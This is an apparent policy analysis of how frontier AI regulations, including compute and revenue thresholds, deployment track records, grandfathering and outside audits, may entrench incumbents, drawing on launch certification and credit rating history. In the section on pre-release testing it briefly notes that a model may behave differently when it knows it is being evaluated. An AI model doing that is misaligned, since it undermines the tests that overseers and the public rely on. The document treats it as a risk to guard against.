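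Somebody has to press for a change to the threshold, and the incumbents have little reason to. A developer that trains models with 10^27 operations has the same duties whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

Lawmakers could instead set the threshold relative to the largest model, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the biggest training run so far. The number of covered firms would then stay fairly steady, and a leader that trained an enormous model would free some of its smaller competitors from regulation. But the rule could then exempt a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, even though that model is no safer than before.

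### Affiliates and modified models

California adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Without this rule, a rich company could avoid the full duties by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. The rule also covers some start-ups that look independent. If an investment firm controls both a frontier start-up with revenue of $10 million and a supermarket chain with revenue of $600 million, the start-up is a large frontier developer. The revenue of a minority investor that does not control the start-up is not counted. Start-ups therefore have a reason to prefer minority investors, which may make some kinds of financing harder to get.

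The rules on modified models matter to the many small companies that adapt somebody else's model instead of training their own. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it (trains it further on specialised data) with another 10^23. The fine-tuning would cost about $56,000 at $2 per chip-hour. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning toward a model's total, so the adapted model is above the threshold.

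It is less clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer. The definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this start-up used only 10^23 operations. The better reading is that it has no duties under the act, but it would need a lawyer to confirm this. A clause saying that nobody has to count another company's compute would have removed the doubt.

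In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission generally treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, far more than a typical fine-tuner uses. Ball's draft statute instead treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. But the draft's size threshold is 25 million monthly users, including those of affiliates, so a small fine-tuner is unlikely to reach it.

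### Turning a coverage threshold into a minimum size

Thresholds harm competition most when someone reuses them for another purpose. Suppose a state agency wants a careful supplier and announces that it will buy AI services only from "large frontier developers in compliance with SB 53". This would exclude any developer with revenue below $500 million, because it cannot be a large frontier developer even if it voluntarily writes a framework, publishes its risk assessments and hires an auditor.

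A licence for companies above the same threshold would have equally strange results. The retailer in the table would qualify because it has $20 billion in revenue, while the laboratory that spends four times as much on AI research would not.

Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, suggests that something similar could happen without a licence. It argues that requirements for independent evaluation and risk reports would let Anthropic's existing safety procedures be written directly into government tender documents. This is a prediction about commercial strategy, not a report of an actual tender. Bidders for public contracts have disputed minimum size requirements before, including in a case about firefighting aircraft, and procurement law has a test for such requirements.

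### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's leaked draft bill set off an argument about where the compute threshold should be. On 17 October 2026, the day after the leak, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, asked on X whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill as it stood would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

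Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks pointed out that the threshold was about one hundredth of the compute used for leading models. Developers of much weaker systems would therefore have to pay for safeguards designed for the strongest ones, which rich laboratories could more easily afford. This applies the general fixed-cost argument against compliance rules to a specific compute threshold.

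iFeng's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) summarises a September interview with Bloomberg in which Sacks called transparency and auditing standards a good idea as long as the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. He also described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, so he would worry about a rule that those two could meet more easily than anyone else.

Anthropic's original proposal, its June framework, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer also earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*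 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Sacks's objection is stronger if the translation dropped the test for developers. Huxiu's summary attributes both tests to the draft, but the body of the article takes them from the June framework. 24/7 Wall St. mentions only the compute threshold. If the draft relied on compute alone, Sacks was right, and the small start-up in the table would be covered immediately after a training run costing as little as $11 million.

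If the draft kept both tests, start-ups would have much less to worry about. The small start-up would be exempt, and so would the retailer, whose revenue comes mostly from outside AI. The well-funded laboratory would be covered because it spends more than $1 billion on research. Huxiu estimates that only five companies currently meet both tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

Part of Sacks's objection still holds, because he wrote "eventually". If training a model above 10^25 operations soon costs only a few million dollars, the compute test will exclude almost nobody, and the bill will cover every company that trains its own general-purpose model and has enough AI-related revenue. As AI spreads into ordinary software, many companies may pass the $500 million revenue threshold. They would be large businesses, and duties costing $15 million a year would take at most 3 per cent of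 their revenue. Still, Huxiu argues that companies already in the market would adapt most cheaply, while each later one would have to pay for a safety team, outside evaluation and a reporting system.

In the statement, Cimino addressed complaints about overriding state laws, the power to block models, the definition of catastrophic risk and how the rules would be updated, but did not answer Sacks directly. Hashim, who thought the bill too weak, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

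Safety advocates and Sacks could both be right, because a bill can cover too many companies and require too little of them. Such a bill would harm competition a lot relative to its benefits, since small developers would pay for evaluations that might not find much. Strict duties on five companies could cost the industry less and protect the public better than weak duties on many.

There is a reasonable case for a low compute threshold when a separate test exempts small developers. A threshold of 10^26 would cover all five companies that Huxiu lists, but 10^25 would also cover their medium-sized models, which may be dangerous if better training methods have made them as capable as the largest models of a few years ago. Without the separate test, the threshold would have to rise repeatedly to keep exempting start-ups.

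### Regulating the developer or testing the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating mainly the developer, while keeping some regulation of particular models and uses. The rules would apply to companies based on characteristics such as their annual spending on AI research or compute, and would often concern their procedures and activities. The state laws already do some of this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover its security, its internal governance and the models it uses privately.

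Unlike a revenue test, a spending test would cover the well-funded laboratory, which has few sales, as soon as it spent $1 billion a year. This fits the safety purpose better, because heavy spending on research and compute is what lets a company build a dangerous model. The laboratory could also afford to comply, since duties costing $15 million would be just over 1 per cent of its research budget. A spending threshold affects only rich firms, whereas one modest training run can put a company over a low compute threshold.

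A spending test might miss a small company that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars, far below the threshold. Companies may also disagree with regulators about what counts as AI research, especially when the same engineers work on ordinary software. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that outsiders can verify, and a private company's research budget is harder to verify than its revenue.

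The most direct alternative is to cover a model based on what it can do, for example if tests find that it gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The duties would then apply to a small but dangerous model and not to a start-up's large but harmless one. The AI Act's underlying criterion is already capability, and exceeding 10^25 training operations only creates a presumption that a model meets it. SB 53 uses compute and revenue to identify large developers, who must then set their own capability thresholds and decide what to do when a model crosses them.

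Capability is hard to use as the only threshold, however, because a developer cannot measure it before the model exists. SB 53's review favours definitions that let a company know early whether the law will cover it, which investors would also want to know. Even developers with no duties under the law would have to pay for tests to find that out, and the expense would be hardest on the smallest.

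A regulator can limit that expense by using a low compute threshold to decide who has to run the tests, then using the results to decide who bears the full duties. The European presumption works somewhat like this, but the developer has to prove that its model falls outside the category, and a start-up may find it cheaper to accept the duties than to argue with the Commission. If the regulator paid for the first round of tests, or ran them itself, the start-up would not have to make that choice.

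## Deployment track records

A regulator who does not trust tests alone can ask how a developer's models have behaved in use, but newcomers have no such record. The hypothetical clause at the start required a company to have offered the service for two years before it could get a licence, and it needed a licence to offer the service, so no newcomer could qualify. Contractors have protested against past-experience requirements in public tenders for much the same reason.

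Requiring a deployment track record completely shuts out newcomers only if the rule covers every place where a company could earn one. If the regulator counts experience gained outside the rule, an applicant for an American licence could first launch in another country or serve a model small enough to need no licence. But launching abroad moves the early risk onto people whose government has no such rule, and experience with a small model may reveal little about a large model.

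The same circular problem can arise without any law. If hospitals buy only models that other hospitals have already used for a year, no new model can get its first buyer. In an ordinary market one hospital will eventually take the risk in return for a lower price, but a legal requirement removes that option.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and that failures are independent. The probability of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make such a run happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n uses without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n.

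After 300 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. After 30,000, it is probably no higher than 1 in 10,000. If 50 million people each use a model once a day for two years, they make 36.5 billion uses. If none of those uses produces a particular kind of failure, the rate of that failure is very probably below 1 in 12 billion. The strongest argument for requiring a deployment record is that no start-up can run that many trials in its laboratory.

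The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. That is reasonable when a model crashes, but less reasonable when it gives a patient plausible but wrong advice or helps a criminal, who has reason to keep quiet. A developer that monitors its model carefully will also find more faults than one that doesn't, so a rule that rewards clean records may reward carelessness.

Uses are rarely independent either. If 300 customers each run the same task 100 times, their 30,000 uses count for little more than 300 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000. It may take months for someone to find a way around a model's safeguards, and then thousands of people may try it in a week.

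Requiring no failures is also different from requiring a low failure rate. One failure in n uses raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. A developer with one failure in 30 billion uses therefore has much better evidence of safety than a developer with none in 30,000, but only the second would meet a requirement of no failures.

### Whether the record carries over to the next model

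When a developer replaces its model, the number of recorded uses, n, strictly speaking returns to zero, because nobody has used the new model yet. Developers usually release a new model because it can do more, and new dangers are likely to come from those added abilities. A model too weak to help with a cyberattack will have a clean record on cyberattacks however poor its safeguards are.

Some evidence about a developer carries over from one model to the next, such as whether it watches for misuse and repairs faults quickly. But when a track record is used to judge the developer, each release counts as one trial, and there are few releases. A company that has released five models without a serious accident could still have a chance as high as 45 per cent of causing one with its next (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit, calculated exactly because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few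 trials). A regulator can also inspect an entrant's monitoring and repair procedures, although it cannot see how they have worked under pressure.

### Whether tests before release can supply the trials

One advantage of testing over ordinary use is that testers can choose the difficult cases. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt to get help with a weapon. Thirty thousand everyday uses will contain about three such attempts, too few to show much. Testers can instead write 3,000 of these requests. If the model handles them all safely, it probably fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts, and therefore on fewer than 1 in 10 million uses overall. A developer relying on ordinary use would need 30 million uses without a failure to support the same bound.

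However, the 3,000 requests have to be as varied as the attempts real people will make. If they are variations on 30 ideas, they are worth closer to 30 trials. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, lists a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" among the possible sources of risk.

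Tests therefore replace only part of a track record. A staged release, in which vetted users get access first and others follow as monitoring results come in, can supply some of the rest. Samwald and colleagues include it among their examples of safety measures. If the first 3,000 varied uses produced no failures, they would support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, which might justify admitting enough people to produce 300,000 uses. A provisional licence could give an entrant legal permission to release in stages.

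### Whether any record can speak to rare disasters

Lawmakers worry most about accidents that kill dozens of people or cost more than $1 billion. For these, it makes more sense to count years of operation than individual uses. After two years without such an accident, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 78 per cent, and lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 accident-free years. Pooling two-year records from five companies lowers it only to 26 per cent, even generously assuming that the companies run equally dangerous models equally well.

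Few people think the true chance is near 78 per cent, but their reasons come from engineering, testing and security, which an entrant can also offer. The two years of service in the hypothetical clause are good evidence about common faults but almost none about the catastrophes that best justify a strict licence.

### Launch certification and SpaceX

Even established rockets have short track records because they fly so rarely, and the US Air Force had to decide how much weight to give those records. Its programme for launching military and intelligence satellites began in 1995 and soon settled on two suppliers, Lockheed Martin and Boeing, which merged their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA) in 2006. According to GAO's *Launch Services New Entrant Certification Guide* (2013), a review by Congress's auditor, ULA made significant savings from the merger, but the programme's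 costs kept rising.

By 2011 other companies were developing rockets, and the Air Force wanted competition back. Its New Entrant Certification Guide borrowed a NASA system that required more proof of a rocket's reliability for more important cargo. The least critical satellites could go on a rocket that had never flown. The most critical, called Class A, needed a rocket in the most proven category, which a company could reach with two to 14 consecutive successful flights. A company that chose fewer flights had to accept more technical review by the government.

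Substituting technical review for flights makes statistical sense. At 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent after fourteen flights without a failure, and 78 per cent after two. The owner of an expensive spy satellite would need more assurance than either record provides, so much of it has to come from technical review, even on the route that requires fourteen flights.

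The Guide gave newcomers few chances to start with less critical missions. In 2011 the U.S. Air Force had said they could gain experience by launching less critical cargo, but GAO found that nearly all national security satellites were in Class A, the most critical category. Officials had no process for reconsidering the classification and thought changes unlikely, partly because of the stigma of calling a mission less critical. They did make two research missions available. Commercial flights also counted if the rocket had an identical configuration, so a newcomer could build its record by flying for private customers.

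All four companies that GAO interviewed said they were satisfied with the Guide itself but complained about the requirements around it. In July 2012 the Air Force revised its technical specification for connecting satellites to rockets. It worked on the revision with ULA and gave the newcomers no chance to comment, and some of the new requirements matched what ULA's rockets could already do. The Air Force also required companies to attach satellites with the rocket standing upright, even if the rocket was designed to be loaded on its side. Officials replied that the satellites were designed for upright loading, which is a real reason, but they also said they would keep the requirement even if a satellite could be adapted at a large saving.

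Newcomers also pointed out that Boeing and Lockheed Martin had competed for contracts in the 1990s before they finished designing their rockets. The Air Force accepted that the criteria for competing had been different, and said the market had been too. According to *U.S. Air Force EELV Falcon 9 Certification Process*, the government followed the older rockets' development closely and certified them before they carried national security satellites. The incumbents had entered by the route with the least flying and the most review, and had contracts to work towards.

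SpaceX applied to certify its Falcon 9 rocket in February 2012 and expected to finish in late 2013. Meanwhile, the Air Force was negotiating to buy up to 36 rockets from ULA over five years. It planned to open up to 14 more missions to competition, but any that newcomers were not ready for in time would probably go to ULA as well. In April 2014, SpaceX sued in the US Court of Federal Claims over the large purchase from ULA without competition. It dropped the suit in January 2015, when the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition, so the court never decided whether the Air Force could rely on certification to justify buying from one supplier.

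The Air Force's technical review held SpaceX up longer than the flights did. In July 2014 the Air Force accepted three successful flights, which *SpaceX gets Air Force certification toward launching military satellites* (2014) called the company's biggest hurdle, but it did not certify SpaceX until May 2015. By then it had spent two years and more than $60 million on the review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Certified for National Security Launches*. Replacing flights with technical review helped a newcomer with a short record, but also made the company dependent on how fast officials worked.

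Prices fell once there was a second supplier. In April 2016 SpaceX won a contract to launch a GPS navigation satellite for about $83 million, which the Air Force said was roughly 40 per cent below ULA's price. ULA did not bid, and launch prices vary with the satellite and its orbit, so one contract is limited evidence. Entry stayed rare, and of the four companies seeking certification in 2013, only SpaceX had it by 2015. A third supplier, Blue Origin, won national security contracts in 2025, after its New Glenn rocket had flown once.

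The Guide required a separate certification for each configuration of a rocket, and a certified rocket that changed substantially had to start the process again. The Air Force later certified an upgraded Falcon 9 and outlined a way to approve further modifications, as DiMascio reported in *U.S. Air Force Certifies Upgraded Falcon 9*. If an AI regulator followed the original rule, every developer would have to earn a new record for each new model. Incumbents would lose most of their advantage, but the public would wait longer for every release.

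### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting securities firms hold less capital against bonds with good ratings if the ratings came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", a phrase it did not define. SEC staff recognised agencies one at a time through informal letters, and a 1997 proposal for a definition never took effect, according to Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006*.

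The staff looked mainly at whether the big users of ratings already considered an agency credible. But the economist Lawrence White (2007) pointed out that an agency needed official recognition before it could expect much attention from bond issuers or regulated investors. The requirement was less circular than the invented clause because agencies could legally sell ratings without recognition, but a newcomer had to find customers for ratings that regulators ignored.

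Shortly before the reform, the SEC recognised five agencies: Moody's, Standard & Poor's, Fitch, Dominion Bond Rating Service and A.M. Best. Moody's and Standard & Poor's held about 80 per cent of the market. Their yearly returns on assets averaged 37 and 39 per cent from 2000 to 2004, against less than 10 per cent in competitive industries, according to Mercatus Center's *An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO)*. Mercatus, a free-market research centre, blamed the SEC's rule for these profits. However, rating agencies' returns on assets look high because they own little besides their reputations. White also expected economies of scale and reputation to keep the number of agencies small under any rule.

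In July 2006 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a finding that SEC staff had "created an artificial barrier to entry for new participants". The Senate's version became law instead that September, as the *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* (U.S. Congress, 2006). The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agency Regulatory Reform* explains that both bills replaced recognition by SEC staff with registration, which was open to any credit rating agency with at least three consecutive years in the business.

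The Act therefore still required a track record, but an agency could earn it by selling ratings to investors before it registered. Congress also gave existing agencies an advantage. Newcomers had to produce statements from ten large institutional investors that had used their ratings for three years, but agencies that already had a letter from the SEC staff were exempt.

CFO reported that seven rating agencies had registered by late June 2007, the original five and two from Japan. Three smaller American agencies followed within a year. This doubled the number of recognised agencies from five to ten, but the three largest kept more than nine tenths of outstanding ratings. Removing most of the legal barrier let more firms in but did little to change the market shares of the firms it had protected for three decades.

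The largest rating agencies' experience also proved a poor guide to how they would handle a new product. They had rated corporate bonds for decades, but in the 2000s they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in value in 2007 and 2008. No firm had a long record in those securities, so a rule that required experience in general directed investors to firms with little experience of the particular risk.

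### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

Neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws on frontier models require a company to have years of deployment experience before it releases a model. But an older model can reduce its developer's later work. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice normally assess each model fully before release and have independent evaluators test it. In the Code's safety chapter, Samwald and colleagues relax some of these duties for a new model that qualifies as a "similarly safe or safer model" compared with an older one.

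To qualify, a new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks than an older "safe reference model", apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also have no reason to foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way, and must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the danger. The developer must compare the models separately for each type of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and justify the result to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body.

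A model can become a reference model by going through the full assessment, which any company can arrange. A model can also qualify if it has "been placed on the market before the publication of this Chapter", meaning before 10 July 2025. In both cases the developer needs "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", which under the Code is "assumed for all models developed by the Signatory itself". There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

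The companies best placed to use the July 2025 date are those that already had advanced models on sale. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the Code's chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. A company that enters in 2026 has no such model. It could try to use another company's, but the Code presumes it can see enough of that model only if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves). That rules out most commercial rivals' models. With a model that anyone can download, the entrant has the parameters but often lacks other information, so it would have to argue that its information is sufficient and leave a wide margin for error.

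A developer whose model is similarly safe for a given risk can skip the outside evaluation of that risk and need not give outside evaluators free access to study the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also need not update its safety report every six months or publish a summary of it. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days or more appropriate for most evaluations, so an exempt developer may save up to a month as well as the evaluator's fee.

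An entrant pays the full cost only until its first model passes, and can then use that model as its reference. A market leader can't use the exemption for a new flagship, because the flagship will score higher than any earlier model. But it can use the exemption for smaller, cheaper models, which are often the ones a start-up has to compete with. If an outside evaluation costs $2 million and the leader releases one flagship and four smaller models a year, it may pay $2 million for all five, while a start-up pays the same for its only model.

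Most of this has a good safety reason, since a weaker version of a model that has passed a full assessment adds little danger. The July 2025 date is harder to defend because it requires no minimum time in use, so a model released on 9 July 2025 could become a reference model after one day. But the date saves the AI Office from demanding assessments of every model already on the market, and it matters less as the models of mid-2025 fall further behind.

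Another exemption in the Code shows that drafters can compare models without favouring the companies that came first. A developer need not follow the Code's security commitments for a model less capable than "at least one model for which the parameters are publicly available for download". Stealing such a model would gain a thief little, because anyone can download a better one. Any company can use this exemption, regardless of who built the public model or when the company entered the market.

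The chairs drafted the safety chapter assuming it would cover only five to 15 companies. As more models pass the EU's compute threshold, many will come from companies with nothing on sale before July 2025. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their safety reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but the Code does not give them a reference model.

### Exemptions for older products

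A grandfathering clause exempts existing products from a new rule, either temporarily or permanently. Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 timeline. A company that launched its model on 1 August 2025 gets two years to prepare, while a rival that launched two days later had to comply immediately and has faced possible enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026.

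The extra time for older models makes sense for some duties, since a developer may be unable to reconstruct training records for a model it finished before the law applied. Reporting serious incidents needs no such delay, because it is as easy for an old model as for a new one. The incumbent's advantage is limited because the exemption applies to the model rather than the company, so its next model gets no extra time. But businesses that have built their software around an older model may keep using it for years, and entrants would like to win those customers.

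A newer exemption could last longer. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or education. The duties for these uses now start on 2 December 2027. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then can keep selling that system without the new duties "as long as the design of that system remains unchanged", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), from the law firm Cuatrecasas.

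Suppose a company sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 and a competitor launches an equally good product a month later. The first company can sell thousands more copies without the new assessment, but the competitor can't sell any until it complies. Start-ups near launch can also get the exemption by making one sale in time. A significant design change ends the exemption, so the first company has a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would make its software safer. As with the cement plants, the older product avoids the cost even if it is more dangerous.

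### Credit for past conduct

Rules can also favour companies that officials already know. A signatory of the EU Code may submit its safety report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office "considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith". The wording doesn't require a track record, but an official who has to decide quickly may find it easier to trust a company that has submitted three reports on time than one that has never submitted any.

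Weighing past conduct in licensing could help entrants or hurt them. If the regulator may refuse a licence because of earlier violations, the rule burdens companies that have operated long enough to commit some. If the regulator gives quicker approval for years without a violation, entrants are at a disadvantage because they have no record. A clause that only told the regulator to "consider the applicant's compliance history" would allow either approach, so an entrant's chances would depend on how an official interpreted its lack of a record.

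## Certificates, audits and approved evaluators

A developer with no track record can ask an outside evaluator to vouch for its model. This is often an entrant's best way to meet a safety rule, since it can hire an evaluator before it has any customers. But the evaluator has to exist, have time, and be acceptable to whoever demanded the certificate.

### From standard to certificate

A certificate depends on several decisions, and an entrant can get stuck at any of them. Someone writes the standard that a model or company has to meet. Someone may then accredit evaluators as competent to check against that standard. An evaluator checks the model or company and issues a certificate or a report. A law or a buyer determines who needs one and by when.

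Established companies usually help to write the standard because they know most about the subject. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out an example in a proposed framework called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. There is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with weapons, and under the proposal a government centre would develop the methods later with the firms being evaluated. A standard written this way can require every company to adopt one company's practices. For example, it might require developers to monitor conversations for misuse. A company that runs its model in its own data centres can do that. A company that lets hospitals run the model on their own machines, to keep patients' records on site, can't, whatever other safeguards it has.

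If the accrediting body approves only one evaluator, that evaluator controls the price and pace of evaluations, and a company it turns away cannot apply to another. Companies refused a private certificate have sometimes sued under antitrust law. An accrediting body can also create such a monopoly by accident, for example by requiring ten years' experience in a field that is five years old.

Having several evaluators helps less if they all depend on the same large clients. An evaluator that earns 60 per cent of its income from one large developer will probably put that client first when jobs conflict. A start-up may also hesitate to show its unreleased model to people who spend most of the year working with its main rival.

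The date by which a certificate is required matters most to a company that has no revenue yet. If a buyer requires a $2 million certificate before considering an offer, the start-up has to find the money without knowing whether it will win the contract. If the buyer requires it only before delivery, the start-up can use the signed contract to raise the money from investors. Bidders for public contracts have often argued with agencies over when certificates are due.

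### Audits in Illinois

Of the three states with frontier laws, only Illinois requires an outside audit, and the state has no list of approved auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

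Not having a list of approved auditors makes it easier for new ones to start up, which should eventually lower prices. Few auditors might pass the competence test in practice, however, since many people with this expertise gained it at the companies that build frontier models, which often pay their staff partly in shares. The Act bars an auditor from having a stake in the developer it audits but does not expressly bar a stake in that developer's competitor, although the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in its report. An entrant could therefore have to choose among auditors who would profit if it failed.

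The Act protects trade secrets. A developer must show the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. This makes it safer for a small company to hire an auditor that also works for its rivals.

NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* explains that the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not what the model can do or whether its safeguards are good enough. An entrant with a simple business can therefore write a simple framework and pay for a simple audit. The drawback is that an incumbent can do the same. NYU Stern criticizes several developers' frameworks for commitments too vague for anyone to verify. A bad report may give the state evidence of a violation, but it doesn't take the model off the market.

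OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had published frameworks, both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

### Audits in the federal bills

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) required a yearly outside audit, much like the one in Illinois, for any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in the top tier also needed continuous assessment by a federally licensed "independent verification organization". A new Under Secretary of Commerce was to oversee licensing and had 180 days to write the rules.

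To get a licence, an evaluator had to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary had to find every element of the plan adequate. The number of evaluators that could pass would have depended on how "independence" was defined. A definition that ruled out anyone who had recently worked for an AI company or taken its money would have excluded many of the people who know how to test these models.

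The duty to hire a verifier would have begun one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after a developer entered the top tier, whichever came later. It was sensible not to require developers to hire a verifier before one existed. But one verifier with room for one client would have started the one-year period for every company in the tier. Requiring enough total capacity for all of them would have prevented this.

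Under the bill, a verifier could also have lost its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would have discouraged careless approvals, but it would also have given verifiers a reason to avoid companies with unfamiliar methods. On the other hand, verifiers would have been immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes, so a new one wouldn't have needed enormous insurance, and they could have hired specialists for parts of an assessment. The drawback of the immunity was that someone injured after a negligent assessment could have sued the verifier only by proving wilful misconduct.

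| Rule | What the evaluator checks | Who approves evaluators | Who must hire one | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The Act's requirements, including the developer's own framework | Nobody | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
| FRONTIER Act (July), audit | The developer's own framework | Nobody | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of $1 billion | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
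| FRONTIER Act (July), assessment | Whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk enough | Under Secretary of Commerce | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of $10 billion | One year after the first licence to a verifier with capacity, or 90 days after qualifying if later |

The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same sponsors, required audits twice a year for developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, preferred the FRONTIER Act for its "strong auditing provisions", according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

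Rep. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revised bill and the MONITOR Act both rely on independent verifiers, as Hashim and colleagues explain, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. With government evaluators, a start-up would not have to find a private firm willing to take it on, and no developer could choose a lenient evaluator. But every company would depend on how many evaluators the government employed and on whether they were free from political pressure. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to report informally to a White House office. A company on bad terms with the administration might prefer a private evaluator.

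### How many evaluators there are

The United States has no official count of auditors qualified to assess frontier models, because no law in force licenses them. Lawmakers have assumed there are too few. An early version of California's SB 53 required yearly audits but delayed them until 2030. According to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, the delay was meant to give a "nascent industry" time to grow. The legislature later dropped the audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still lists strengthening the state's "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" among the work to be done.

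California has since tried to increase the supply of auditors. According to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026), the legislature approved SB 813 in August 2026. The bill provides for a state commission to publish standards, procedures and criteria for AI auditors, according to another California State Assembly analysis. With public criteria, a new auditing firm would know in advance how to qualify.

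Suppose that four evaluators can each complete three frontier assessments a year, or 12 in total. Five large developers that each need a report every six months would use ten, and a sixth would use the other two. If this leaves too few assessments for everyone else and evaluators raise their prices until demand falls, small developers will drop out first. A market leader whose new model will bring in $100 million a month can pay a great deal to avoid a month's wait. A start-up that expects first-year sales of $60 million loses only $5 million by waiting a month, so it will be outbid even if the delay threatens its survival.

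The White House accord may soon test this. Its six signatories must hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but their minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, according to Stan. The companies will therefore choose auditors before settling everything the auditors should check, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The accord is voluntary and doesn't bind start-ups that haven't signed it. However, six of the world's richest companies will be looking for auditors in the same month, and those they hire will gain the kind of experience that Illinois will require from 2028. By the time smaller companies need auditors, the most experienced ones may already have long relationships with the incumbents.

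Frontier audits have no established price or duration, since the first compulsory ones are more than a year away. The Illinois law sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for receiving the report, so a backlog of audits would do less harm there than under a law that required a finished certificate before release.

### Security approval for government AI services

American cloud companies already face a certification system of this kind. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, a cloud service needs a security authorisation before federal agencies use it for government data. An accredited private assessor normally tests the service. Companies can choose among several dozen assessors, but the cost is still high. In a 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office, companies' own estimates of the cost of authorisation ranged from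 about $300,000 to more than $3 million. The process often took a year or longer.

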